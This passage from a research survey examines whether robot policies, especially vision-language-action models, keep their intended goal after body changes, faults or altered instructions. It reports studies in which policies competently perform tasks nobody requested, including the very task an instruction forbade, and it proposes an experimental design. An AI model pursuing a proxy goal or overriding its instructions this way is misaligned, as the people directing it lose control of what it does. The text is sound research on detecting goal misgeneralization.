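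The hand's mistakes are also evidence about its goal. It sometimes turned the wrong face by accident, then usually turned that face back and continued with the step it had been given. A policy that only replayed a practised movement would probably not undo the error. But Akkaya and colleagues saw this on an undamaged hand and did not count how often it happened.

More recent walking policies cope with larger changes. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one policy on about 100,000 generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The policy receives no description of its body, but its memory can reach back about 18 seconds and carries over after a fall. In simulations of ten commercial robots not used in training, it covered an average of 96% of the distance to a random target. A version with a short memory and a description of its body covered 78%.

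The researchers also altered real robots in ways that had not occurred in training. When they locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forward at first but was walking on the other three legs within two to three seconds. On another robot they locked the wheels, and it switched from rolling to walking, then rolled again when they released them. After they cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before it found that wide swings of the thighs would move it forward. (A caption gives the time as tens of seconds.)

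During those first seconds, "step in place" described the robot's behaviour well, but not its goal. The robot kept changing its movements until it was walking again, with no reward signal and in a body it had never had. Kenton and colleagues ask whether a system adapts when its actions have new effects. By that test, this recovery supports treating the policy as an agent that aims to move forward.

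Engineers are applying the same idea to heavier machines. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) describes a 68 kg four-legged robot that infers from its own movements which joint has lost power and adjusts the timing of its steps. *FT-WBC* (2026) points out, however, that work on fault tolerance in legged robots has concentrated on locomotion alone. A damaged robot whose only task is to walk as commanded could visibly pursue few wrong goals, while a robot arm that follows varied instructions could pursue many more.

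### Locked joints in a vision-language-action model

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested two VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. The simulated arm has seven joints, which they numbered from 0 at the base to 6 at the wrist. For each fault, they ran 2,000 episodes across 40 tasks.

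One of the models, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, succeeded in 96.6% of episodes with a healthy arm and in 48.4% on average with one joint locked. The other, OpenVLA-OFT, fell from 95.8% to 42.3%. The results for π0.5 varied widely depending on which joint was locked, as these success rates show.

| Faulty joint | Locked | Locked, with inverse kinematics | Locked, with learned correction | High friction | High friction, with learned correction |
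|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 54.7% | 72.2% | 60.5% | 69.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.0% | 32.2% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 33.3% | 56.1% | 44.0% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.9% | 6.6% |
| 4 | 85.2% | 83.5% | 87.6% | 84.3% | 86.0% |
| 5 | 86.9% | 82.2% | 91.2% | 89.0% | 92.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 68.8% | 73.8% | 67.7% | 72.3% |
| Average | 48.4% | 46.8% | 55.2% | 55.1% | 59.2% |

Joint 1 mainly moves the arm up and down, and locking it makes many of the tasks impossible. A score of zero with this joint locked is therefore no evidence of what goal the policy has, and little evidence of how skilled it is.

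Jo and colleagues used friction to distinguish impossible tasks from badly executed ones, since a stiff joint can in principle still reach every position. Average success fell to 61.4% with 150 times the normal friction in one joint, and to 55.1% with 300 times. They conclude that physical impossibility cannot explain the whole drop in success.

The conclusion is probably right, but the friction results alone support it only weakly. At the highest friction setting, the success rate for every joint except joint 1 was within seven points of the rate with that joint locked. The researchers had left the motors' maximum force unchanged, so some of these joints may hardly have moved. The learned correction is better evidence because it raised success with a stiff joint 2 from 44.0% to 55.6%, so the arm must have been able to do the task in at least some of the episodes that π0.5 had failed.

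In another test, the researchers locked a joint for a while, then released it and let the policy continue. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy succeeded. The arm worked normally after the release, so the remaining failures must come from the situation the fault had left behind. The arm may be in a posture that didn't occur in training, or it may have pushed an object out of reach. Neither would show that the policy had acquired a different goal.

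Identifying the faulty joint was not enough to improve success. *Inverse kinematics* calculates the joint angles that put a robot's hand in a desired position. Jo and colleagues gave an inverse kinematics program the locked joint's identity and used it to move the hand as close as possible to π0.5's target position at each step. Average success fell slightly, to 46.8%. They attribute this to the program correcting each step in isolation, which lets small errors build up until the arm reaches postures unfamiliar to the policy.

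Training on disturbed commands did not help either. With a locked joint, π0.5 scored 47.5% after training with RobustVLA, a method that teaches a VLA to withstand disturbances to its images, instructions and actions. Random errors in commands tend to average out over many steps, but a locked joint distorts the movement the same way every time.

### Whether the frozen policy still had a usable target

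The correction that did help is a small network that adjusts the frozen VLA's commands. To train it, Jo and colleagues recorded the hand's path with a healthy arm, then started again from the same position with a locked joint. Whenever the hand was more than two centimetres from the next point on the healthy path, they calculated a command that would bring it back, and the network learned to predict the difference between that command and the VLA's. A second network estimates from recent joint movements whether there is a fault and where. The correction changes only the direction and distance of the hand's movement, while the VLA still controls the hand's rotation and the gripper.

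The correction, trained on locks of joints 0, 2, 4, 5 and 6, raised average success on those joints from 66.7% to 76.2%, closing just under a third of the gap to a healthy arm. It also helped with friction, which was absent from its training, and success with a healthy arm stayed at about 97%. When a real arm with a locked joint had to move a bowl, π0.5 failed every trial without the correction and succeeded in most trials with it.

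In the recovered episodes, the VLA must still have turned and closed the gripper at suitable moments, which suggests that it was working on the right task. But the correction could have hidden the VLA pursuing a wrong target, because it had learned where the hand goes in successful episodes, with separate training for each group of tasks. If the VLA had started to steer the damaged arm towards the wrong object, the correction might have pulled the arm back, and the episode would have counted as a success.

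*CAPABLE* (Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues, 2026) trained a correction without using recorded paths. Its network estimates how much of each commanded movement every joint carries out and how that joint moves the hand. The network uses the same weights for all seven joints, so what it learns from a fault in one can apply to another. With joint 2 locked, a fault excluded from training, the correction raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on 28 LIBERO tasks from 24.8% to 59.3%.

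With joint 2 locked, the frozen model had scored zero on 16 of those 28 tasks. Even perfect success on the other 12 would have produced an average of only 43%, so the correction must have led to success on some tasks where the model had always failed. The correction could change each arm command by at most a tenth of the maximum and could not change the gripper commands. Such a large gain from such small changes fits Khoshnazar and colleagues' description of a VLA with a stalled motor as still issuing actions that are correct for the task.

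This does not prove that the target came from the frozen policy, because they trained the correction on task success, and small corrections at every step can add up to a different target. Zhang and colleagues' command correction is cleaner evidence, since it compares intended with actual movement and does not learn what the task is. When such a correction restores success, the target must have come from the frozen policy. However, it worked on weak and delayed motors, and the result may not extend to a locked joint, which can require a different route to the same target.

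### What varied bodies do to a proxy goal

If a policy has learned a proxy goal, training it on more bodies may just make it better at pursuing that proxy. The argument for this can be put in terms of α, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues use for the share of training episodes that penalize the proxy. Let $b$ be the body in an episode and $c$ everything else about the situation, such as the position of the cup. Suppose that training draws the two independently, as Peng and colleagues did with dynamics and targets. Let $D(b,c)$ be 1 if pursuing the proxy in that episode does badly by the true goal, and 0 otherwise. Then

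$$\alpha=\sum_b\sum_c \rho(b)\,\rho(c)\,D(b,c),$$

where $\rho(b)$ and $\rho(c)$ are the probabilities of the body and the situation.

For the proxy "reach for the usual spot on the table", $D$ depends only on where the cup is. The probabilities of the bodies sum to 1 and drop out of the calculation, so α is the same for one body as for a million. If α is small, Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem still allows training to end with a policy that pursues only the proxy. The theorem covers changes of body because a "level" in their framework includes the rule for what each action does. It assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in. That assumption is a better fit for a policy that knows or can infer its body than for one that merely tolerates hidden faults.

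CoinRun provides some support by analogy. Agents trained on varied terrain still learned to go right rather than seek the coin, and moving the coin in a few training levels did much to correct this. Varying an agent's body may likewise leave a wrong goal in place, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Training on varied bodies can penalize proxies tied to the body, such as the elbow goal, but which ones it removes depends on what the designers vary. The table shows whether training would penalize each of three proxies for "bring the fingers to the cup".

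| Proxy | Motor strength varies | Forearm length varies | Cup position varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a fixed series of motor commands | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Straighten the elbow, then close the fingers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reach for the usual spot on the table | No | No | Yes |

The reply is therefore right about fixed motor patterns and gaits, but ordinary domain randomization may be too narrow to remove the elbow goal. Peng and colleagues varied the mass of the arm's links but not their length, and they varied the table's height by only four centimetres. *LocoFormer* and the morphology-transfer experiments vary the shape of the body, so they should remove more of these proxies.

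Even then, a policy that learned a separate elbow angle for each forearm would reach the usual spot on the table with every forearm. Training on varied bodies would have replaced the goal of reaching a certain elbow angle with the goal of reaching that spot.

Automatic methods for choosing the training conditions don't necessarily solve this. Automatic domain randomization widens its ranges when the policy scores well, and a policy with a proxy goal scores well wherever the proxy and the true goal coincide. The methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend, which select the levels with the largest shortfalls, would find a moved cup, but only if the designers let the cup's position vary as well as the body.

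Both the argument and the reply are predictions. No published experiment seems to have trained otherwise identical policies with and without varied bodies and then compared their goals. Peng and colleagues and Akkaya and colleagues varied the targets as well as the dynamics, so their robots' success in following those targets doesn't show what varying the bodies alone would have done. The calculation of α identifies the proxies that the reward fails to rule out, but it doesn't predict which goal a policy will learn. A policy with unreliable motors cannot depend on memorized movements and has to keep checking where its hand is. It might then track the cup more closely, which would favour the true goal, or it might track only the distance to the usual spot.

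The independence assumption can also fail because designers sometimes change the reward along with the body. In *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026), some reward terms apply only under particular faults. When one leg fails, training directly rewards the robot for shifting its weight towards the healthy legs. This helps it stay upright, but the policy might also learn a new proxy, "lean away from the bad leg".

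## Robot policies that competently do the wrong task

Since 2025, several experiments have found vision-language-action models (VLAs), which may have learned hundreds of tasks, skilfully doing one that nobody asked for. In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers kept the same robot arm and changed the camera, the scene or the instruction. The results still matter for embodiment shifts because one likely cause is the way engineers pool data from many different robots.

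### How pooled data ties a task to a setup

VLAs learn mostly by imitation. People steer a robot through a task by remote control, and training adjusts the policy's weights until the policy outputs similar commands in similar situations. These demonstrations are expensive, so laboratories pool them. According to He and Xu, the Open X-Embodiment (OXE) pool holds about a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. Each laboratory recorded its share with its own robots, tables, cameras and list of tasks.

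Suppose one laboratory records a white arm stacking plates on a wooden table, and another records a black arm wiping a steel counter. The instruction predicts the right movements, but so do the colour of the arm, the surface and the camera angle. A policy that chose its task from the arm's colour alone would match every demonstration. If the first laboratory then bought a black arm and instructed it to stack plates, that policy would wipe instead. The arm's colour would be a *shortcut*, a feature that is irrelevant to the task but that the policy uses because it predicted the right action in training.

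*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that OXE is fragmented in this way. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 occurred in more than one of its datasets. Images from different datasets also formed separate clusters, while images from different ordinary photo collections overlapped.

They then gave three policies trained on OXE the instruction "put the spoon on the towel" in SIMPLER, a simulator with realistic versions of two OXE setups, Bridge and RT-1. The spoon task comes from Bridge. All three policies consistently picked up a coke can instead, which is a task found only in RT-1.

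The written account doesn't specify the robot, the scene or the number of trials in this test. Because the policies could only pick up a can if one was present, the test most likely used the RT-1 robot in its usual scene, with a spoon and towel added. If so, the robot, background and camera all matched the RT-1 setup, and the test can't show which of these cues the policies followed.

### Two cameras and two bags

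Xing and colleagues isolated a single cue, camera viewpoint, in an experiment on a real arm. They fine-tuned π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, on 20 demonstrations of each of two tasks. The instruction to put a tissue bag on a plate always came with images from the left camera, and the instruction to put a snack bag there always came with images from the right. Both bags were on the table throughout. When π0 received the instruction for one bag with the view that had been paired with the other, it acted on the bag that matched the view.

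In a similar setup, people scored videos of the trials. A trial scored 1 if the policy clearly did the task that matched the camera, 0.5 if its behaviour was mixed or unclear, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, successfully or not. The shortcut degree is the average of these scores.

| Training data | Shortcut degree | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each task filmed from one viewpoint | 0.6 | 0.2 |
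| With a third object added, filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| With artificial images of each task from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

This scoring distinguishes doing the wrong task from attempting the right one clumsily. With the third object, a quarter of the trials still failed, but in all of them the arm was attempting the right task. With the original data, 80% of the trials failed. If the successful trials scored 0, an average of 0.6 means that the policy clearly did the wrong task in at least 40% of all trials. These figures are rough because the related tests used only ten trials per condition.

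The demonstrations with the third object made the camera useless for choosing between that object and a bag, so the policy had to use the instruction, even though these demonstrations included neither of the missing pairings of bag and camera.

In simulation, Xing and colleagues gradually made the training data more varied and found that policies stopped using the shortcut before they could do the right task, so a policy can lose its wrong goal while its success rate is still zero.

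### How closely the setup predicts the task

Xing and colleagues also derive a formula for the link between a relevant feature $u$, such as the task, and an irrelevant one $v$, such as the viewpoint. It uses the mutual information $I(u,v)$, which is the number of bits that one feature reveals about the other, and the entropies $H(u)$ and $H(v)$, which measure in bits how varied each feature is:

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}$$

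The link is 0 if the features are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. Suppose a pool combines two equally large datasets that share no tasks or viewpoints, and that within each dataset the viewpoint is unrelated to the task.

1. The viewpoint reveals which of the two datasets a recording came from, which is one bit, and reveals nothing more about the task. So $I(u,v)=1$.
2. The variety of tasks in the pool is the average variety within the datasets, plus one bit for the choice of dataset: $H(u)=\tfrac12\big(H(u_1)+H(u_2)\big)+1$. The same holds for $v$.
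3. Substituting these gives

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{C+4},\qquad C=H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2).$$

$C$ is the total diversity within the datasets. With one task and one viewpoint in each dataset, as in the bag experiment, $C=0$ and the link is 1. With two equally common tasks and two equally common viewpoints in each dataset, all four entropies are one bit, so $C=4$ and the link is 0.5.

In the second case, the viewpoint still identifies the dataset with certainty. But knowing the dataset now leaves two possible tasks, and the policy needs the instruction to choose between them.

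Sharing a task between the datasets also weakens the link by making the viewpoint less informative. If the third object made up half of each dataset, the viewpoint would provide only half a bit of information about the task, and the link would be 0.4.

The paper also gives an upper bound on the link when datasets overlap. This bound falls to zero when the datasets share all their tasks and viewpoints, but the proof works only if the shared tasks and viewpoints are equally common in both datasets. Suppose each dataset contains both tasks and both viewpoints, but 90% of its recordings show its own task and, independently, 90% use its own viewpoint. The bound is then zero, but the true link is about 0.32. So a few crossover demonstrations can leave much of the link in place, and the formula does not predict how many a policy needs before its behaviour changes.

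Adding variety carelessly can even strengthen a shortcut. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each of ten tasks its own viewpoint, the success rate of MiniVLA, a small VLA, fell to zero on new pairings of task and viewpoint.

The formula treats the two features symmetrically, so it can't explain why policies follow the camera rather than the instruction. Xing and colleagues suggest that images differ more between datasets than instructions do, and that training picks up the larger differences first. Their supporting calculation is for a linear model, which is far simpler than a VLA.

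### When the instruction makes little difference

LIBERO has become the usual simulator for testing whether VLAs follow instructions. In most of its task groups, each scene comes with only one task, so a policy can infer the task from the scene alone. *LIBERO-X* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such data encourages policies to memorize and replay a few movements.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed LIBERO's tasks in seven ways and tested ten models. They report that moving the camera or changing the arm's starting pose can reduce success from 95% to below 30%, but the effect varies greatly between models.

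| Model | Original | Camera moved | New starting pose | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 26.8% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 73.2% |

Of these changes, a new starting pose is closest to an embodiment shift because the joint angles are unfamiliar, but the arm is the same.

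With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on object-fetching tasks as it had with the original instruction, and clearly worse only on long tasks. When Fei and colleagues asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where the training instructions had always named the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to do the original task instead.

Rewording the instruction lowered OpenVLA's performance by 50 percentage points and π0's by 33, so Fei and colleagues' conclusion that models tend to ignore instructions completely is too strong for some models.

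Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, gave three VLAs instructions that contradicted the scene, such as "pick up the white bowl" when the only bowl was black. The models usually completed the original task, doing so in more than 90% of trials for most combinations of model and instruction. π0.5 did the original task in 93.6% of trials with contradictory spatial instructions, such as a request to put a bottle under a cabinet when the original task was to put it on top. Putting the bottle on top is harder to defend than picking up the black bowl, which could be a sensible guess at what the speaker meant.

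*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) adds 59 new tasks, all possible to carry out, to LIBERO's existing scenes, changing only what the robot is asked to do. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of trials on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. When the instruction named a new destination, such as the stove instead of the plate, π0.5 failed all 260 trials.

### Which task the robot does instead

In LIBERO-Goal, unlike the other task groups, all ten tasks share one scene and only the instruction distinguishes them. Researchers can therefore use it to check whether a policy that has to use language follows the instruction's meaning.

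Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, tested OpenVLA with prohibitions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove". They checked at every step whether any of the ten tasks was complete, so they could record what the robot did as well as whether it obeyed. The robot did the forbidden task in 95 of 120 trials and completed no task in the other 25. In matched cases, it did a task about as often after a prohibition as after a plain request. The ten training instructions contained no negations, so OpenVLA had no examples to show it how "not" should change its behavior.

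When the instruction changed partway through a task, OpenVLA followed the new instruction in 35% of 285 trials, completed a wrong task in 8% and completed nothing in 57%. *RoboThink* (2026), which describes a system in which a reasoning model monitors a robot policy, notes that a policy can follow a corrected instruction only from familiar states, not from the middle of the wrong task. This is a likely explanation for the trials in which OpenVLA completed nothing, so many of them may be capability failures.

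In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) labelled what π0.5 did in 381 trials with altered scenes or instructions. It followed a familiar behaviour in 69% of trials, usually the original task and sometimes another task from training. It followed the changed request at least approximately in 27%, and failed to move coherently in only 4%. Excluding trials where the familiar behaviour was still acceptable, it followed a familiar behaviour in 87% of the remaining 291. NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7 showed a similar pattern.

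π0.5 was not just replaying fixed movements. When the researchers moved its target by ten centimetres, it generally adjusted its reach. In nine trials they both swapped two objects and shifted them. Each time, π0.5 tracked whichever object now stood roughly where the target used to be, even though the instruction named the other one.

Interventions inside the models suggest that a distinct internal signal selects the task. Srivastava and Aqlan added a fixed pattern to OpenVLA's signals for the instruction's words at an early layer. This made the robot do a different task in 12 of 18 trials, while fixed patterns at the later layers they tried never did. A signal that indicated the task was also about as strong for "not X" as for "X".

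Chen and colleagues replaced π0.5's internal summary of the scene and instruction with the summary for another task. The arm ended up closer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of 200 without the replacement. It never completed the other task, perhaps because the substituted summary did not include the current view of the scene.

### What has helped so far

More demonstrations help if they show the same instruction requiring different movements in visibly different scenes. Chen and colleagues trained policies on pairs of demonstrations built this way. On a real arm, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40, with the same number of demonstrations. In one early version, success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24% because mirroring the scenes front to back changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar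 parts of the image.

Adding new instructions to old scenes has worked less well. Training π0.5 on one of Hou and Zhao's new tasks raised its success on that task from under 4% to 90%. But training on 16 new tasks together, without the original ones, reduced average success on those 16 from 26.2% to 6.2%.

Other methods change the model or how it uses its inputs. *APT* (2026) attributes poor instruction following partly to how the part of the model that produces movements is trained. This part starts from random weights and is usually trained alongside the language model, so *APT* trains it on images and actions first. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues increase the influence of the instruction while the model runs, without retraining. With contradictory spatial instructions in LIBERO-Goal, this cut π0's completion rate on the original task from 76.4% to 36.4%, but π0.5's rose slightly, from 93.6%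 to 96.2%.

*Leap-VLA*, a model from November 2026, is somewhat better at following a changed request. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) report 20.4% success when only the task changes in a familiar scene, compared with 0% to 6.8% for earlier models. When object positions were swapped, the success rate was only 9.5%. The model also scored 68.4% on the "robot embodiment" part of LIBERO-Plus, but that part changes the arm's starting pose, so the score is weak evidence of how the model would control a different arm.

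The same developers trained a version of the model to stay still and write a short description of the scene when an instruction mentions an object that isn't there. It then didn't move in any of the mismatched trials and still completed all 20 feasible ones. They also trained a separate check to block impossible instructions. Its first version blocked everything, because all its examples of impossible instructions came from one kind of scene and it had learned the shortcut of recognizing that scene.

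### Whether this is goal misgeneralization

Srivastava and Aqlan describe a VLA that competently does a task its instructions exclude as an embodied instance of goal misgeneralization. This fits Shah and colleagues' definition, which requires that the policy still be capable of the intended task. A robot can obey "do not put the bowl on the stove" by standing still, so OpenVLA was surely capable of obeying. The π0 policy with the two cameras probably qualifies too, since a modest amount of extra data made it follow the instruction in most trials. In both cases the robot did something recognizable and often skilful.

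Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behaviour and capability, not by the method of training. The definition can therefore apply to these policies, despite the objection that they never received a reward and are doing what they were trained to do, which is to imitate what people did in similar-looking situations. In the experiment with the bags, "follow the instruction" and "follow the camera" fitted every demonstration equally well, like the two candidate goals in CoinRun.

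Imitation gives a reason to suspect that the apparent goals are shallow. A robot whose goal was to get the coke can would search for it if someone moved it across the table, and would reach around an obstacle to get it. The experiments with the spoon and the bags did not test for this. A policy that tracks an object over ten centimetres is not replaying a fixed recording, but it could be following a reactive rule such as "close the gripper on whatever stands here". If π0.5 followed such a rule, it would go after the wrong object after a swap. The comparison of agents and devices might therefore classify some of these policies as devices.

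Alternatively, the policy may aim to carry out the instruction but misidentify it. This would resemble miscalibration, except that the false belief would be about the request instead of the body. Chen and colleagues found some evidence that fits this. They examined 45 trials in which π0.5 had switched to another familiar task, and compared its internal state with the states that each of the ten training instructions would have produced in the same scene. In 34 trials, the closest match was the state for the instruction describing the task it actually did. But a wrong goal would produce the same pattern, because the instruction normally sets a VLA's goal.

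On balance, the clearest cases count as goal misgeneralization in the behavioural sense. They are weaker evidence of a lasting goal than CoinRun is, because a VLA may stop doing the wrong task once someone moves the camera or rewords the request.

### What a change of body alone would add

If a camera counts as part of the body, the experiment with the bags comes closest to showing a policy pursue the wrong goal after an embodiment shift. But the arm stayed the same, π0 had seen both camera positions in training, and only the pairing of camera position and instruction was new.

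In pooled data, the camera, table and tasks usually change along with the robot, so the result with the spoon and the can doesn't show whether the arm alone can determine which task the policy performs. A test could change only the arm and keep the scene, camera and instruction the same. If the new arm reached clumsily for the spoon, the policy would have lost skill. If it smoothly picked up the can, the policy would be using the robot's body as a shortcut for choosing the task. Replacing a worn-out arm with a different model of arm could then change the robot's task as well as its skill.

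A shortcut based on the robot's body may also need its own remedy. He and Xu describe a 2026 study which found that broad variety in the data helps with changes in appearance, while changes in the robot's shape call for paired demonstrations of the same task by different robots. Reorganizing existing data this way improved transfer between real robots by 22.5%.

The main practical difficulty is that few VLAs can control an unfamiliar arm at all. He and Xu found only a few systems that had done so zero-shot, and only on a few pairs of arms. A robot that cannot complete any task in its new body gives little evidence about which task it was attempting.

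## How to test goals by changing the body

No published study seems to have changed only a robot's body and scored the goal it pursued, but two papers from 2026 each provide half of such a test.

In *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints*, Hwang, Seo and Won (2026) tested five published vision-language-action models (VLAs) in LIBERO, changing the robot's body while keeping the scene and task the same. The changes were a new gripper, a new arm, a rotated base or a different motor response. With only a new arm, the four policies with a wrist camera lost at most 19% of their successes. With any of three industrial grippers, no policy succeeded in more than 30 of 120 trials, although each gripper could lift the bowl when controlled by a script.

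Hwang and colleagues also changed the simulated gripper's appearance without changing its physics. X-VLA's successes fell from 89 in 100 to none, and π0.5's from 82 to 2. The robot could still move as before, so the policies may have relied on a shortcut based on its appearance and gone for the wrong object. Or they may have gone for the right object but misjudged where the fingertips were, because the new image showed them 42 millimetres beyond their real position. The researchers counted only successes, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

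*Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) records what the robot was aiming at. On a real robot that was new to it, π0.5 reached the cube named in the instruction in 80% of trials, and unfamiliar objects in 70%, but grasped none of them. The paper attributes the failure to hardware differences, such as the gripper and the position of the top camera. π0.5's aim evidently transferred better than its grasp, but without the same trials on a robot from its training, we can't tell whether its aim also got worse.

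Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, ran a test similar to reversing the corridor robot's motors. They had GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, choose each movement of a simulated two-armed robot, and then reversed the signs of its coordinates. The model picked up the requested object in four of the eight layouts it had solved with normal coordinates. The table held several objects, and lifting the wrong one scored zero, the same as lifting nothing.

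Astra attached a note to each command, and the notes are more informative than the score. In one trial it set off towards a pair of scissors, but its wrist camera then showed the near edge of the table. It wrote that its forward/back estimate had been reversed, turned back towards the scissors and eventually lifted them. Its target stayed the same while its belief about directions changed. (The description of its controls listed the reversed limits of each coordinate, which may have given it a hint.)

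### Two bodies and two targets

A test of the goal needs two targets as well as two bodies. Suppose the cup always stands on a blue coaster in training, so "go to the cup" and "go to the coaster" earn the same reward. The experimenter tests the arm with its old forearm and with a longer one. With each forearm, the cup stands on the coaster in half the trials, and in the other half the cup and coaster are on opposite sides of the table.

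| | Cup on the coaster | Cup and coaster apart |
|---|---|---|
| Old body | Confirms that the policy learned the task | Shows which target it already favoured |
| New body | Shows how much skill remains, whichever target it pursues | Shows which target it favours now |

Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiment covers the top row. Most morphology-transfer experiments cover the left column, because they use many robot bodies but have only one way to earn the reward.

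In every trial, the experimenter records whether the fingers first close on the cup, the coaster or neither. The coaster should not be directly behind the cup, because a robot that fails to adjust for its arm's new length would overshoot the cup and land on the coaster by accident.

A proxy goal defined by the body's movements, such as "straighten the elbow, then close the fingers," needs a different layout. No object marks its target, and the position where the fingers close changes with the forearm, so the experimenter has to calculate it for each forearm. The same movement achieves both the proxy and the intended goal only if the cup is at that position.

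*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also changes one part of the decision problem at a time, in a gridworld. But it changes the dynamics by making the obstacles move, which alters the scene. A test of the body would instead have to change what the agent's commands do.

### Controls

The old-body trials should use the same software as the new-body trials. Hwang and colleagues found that OpenVLA's success rate on one group of tasks ranged from 68% to 88% with the same weights and body, depending on how they seeded the simulator and which version they ran. A researcher who compares new-body results with somebody else's published baseline could mistake that difference for an effect of the body.

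To find out what the new body can do, the experimenter trains a fresh controller on it, once to reach the cup and once to reach the coaster. This measures the limits of the body but not the remaining skill of the original policy. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, suggest a way to measure that too. They asked language models to build towers from blocks whose heights the models had to measure. Most models measured a block well when that was the whole task, but less carefully when it was one step in a larger task. Their measure of goal-directedness compares actual performance with what the agent's own abilities would allow:

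$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full use}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]$ is the average reward the agent earns. The other two terms are the average rewards for random actions and for an agent that makes full use of the same abilities.

For the arm, the experimenter can estimate the policy's ability by putting only the cup on the table. Suppose the policy then reaches the cup in 50% of trials, but in only 24% when the coaster is also there, and random movement reaches it in 2%. The policy's goal-directedness towards the cup is $(24-2)/(50-2)\approx0.46$. The arm and the cup are the same in both cases, so lack of skill cannot explain the drop from 50% to 24%.

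The experimenter should also swap the positions of the cup and the coaster in half of the trials. A longer arm may swing more easily to the left, and if the coaster were always there, the experimenter could mistake this ease of movement for a preference for the coaster. Swapping also reveals whether a policy goes to the same place regardless of which object is there, as π0.5 sometimes did when Chen and colleagues swapped objects.

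Next, the agent needs a chance to learn about its new body. Before the trials begin, an adaptive policy can move its new arm over an empty table, with no reward and no target. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes inferring an agent's intentions from how its behaviour changes when someone alters its environment. Both this method and the procedure of Kenton and colleagues assume that the agent responds optimally, which no robot does in its first seconds with a new arm.

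A frozen policy cannot learn from such a period, but the experimenter can correct its commands. Hwang and colleagues did this with six short test movements, forwards and backwards along three axes. They fitted a matrix $M$ that turns each command into the movement that follows, did the same for the original robot to get $M_0$, and then replaced each movement command $a$ with

$$M^{-1}M_0\,a.$$

The new robot then moves approximately as the old one would have. When the robot's base was rotated by 30 degrees, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 120 trials without this correction and in 110 with it. The target must have come from the frozen policy, as with the command correction in *RoboAda*.

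Some corrections are much less effective. In *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* by Sagar and Senanayake (2026), one correction used the temperature, current and voltage of worn motors but raised success only from 25.6% to 31.8%. If a frozen policy fails to recover, the experimenter should first check that the correction works.

A final control is to run the test on agents whose goals are already known. *Building Generalization Into Behavior Generation Via Adaptive Compositions of Regularities* (2026) describes a robot with an explicitly written goal to stay a set distance from a target and reduce its uncertainty about the target's location. When the researchers removed its ability to move sideways, it turned, drove forward and turned back towards the target as needed. The test should classify such a robot as having an intact goal, and a recorded movement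 played back on the new arm as having no goal. If it misclassifies either one, its results for a trained policy deserve little trust.

### An example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. The experimenter places the cup and the coaster apart and runs 100 trials with the old body and 100 with each of two new bodies.

| | Reached the cup | Reached the coaster | Reached neither | Cup's share of arrivals |
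|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old body | 80 | 15 | 5 | 84% |
| New body A | 40 | 8 | 52 | 83% |
| New body B | 24 | 24 | 52 | 50% |

Body A halves the number of arrivals but barely changes the cup's share of them, which points to lost capability. Body B fails to reach either target as often as body A does, but its arrivals are evenly split between the two targets, which suggests a changed goal. If the policy is frozen, a "changed goal" can only mean that the same weights favour another target when given observations from a different body.

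The even split has another possible explanation. Suppose a retrained controller could reach either target 95% of the time with the old body, but with body B it reaches the cup 50% of the time and the coaster 90%. A policy that still sets out for the cup as often as before would then produce a share of

$$\frac{0.842\times0.5}{0.842\times0.5+0.158\times0.9}\approx0.75.$$

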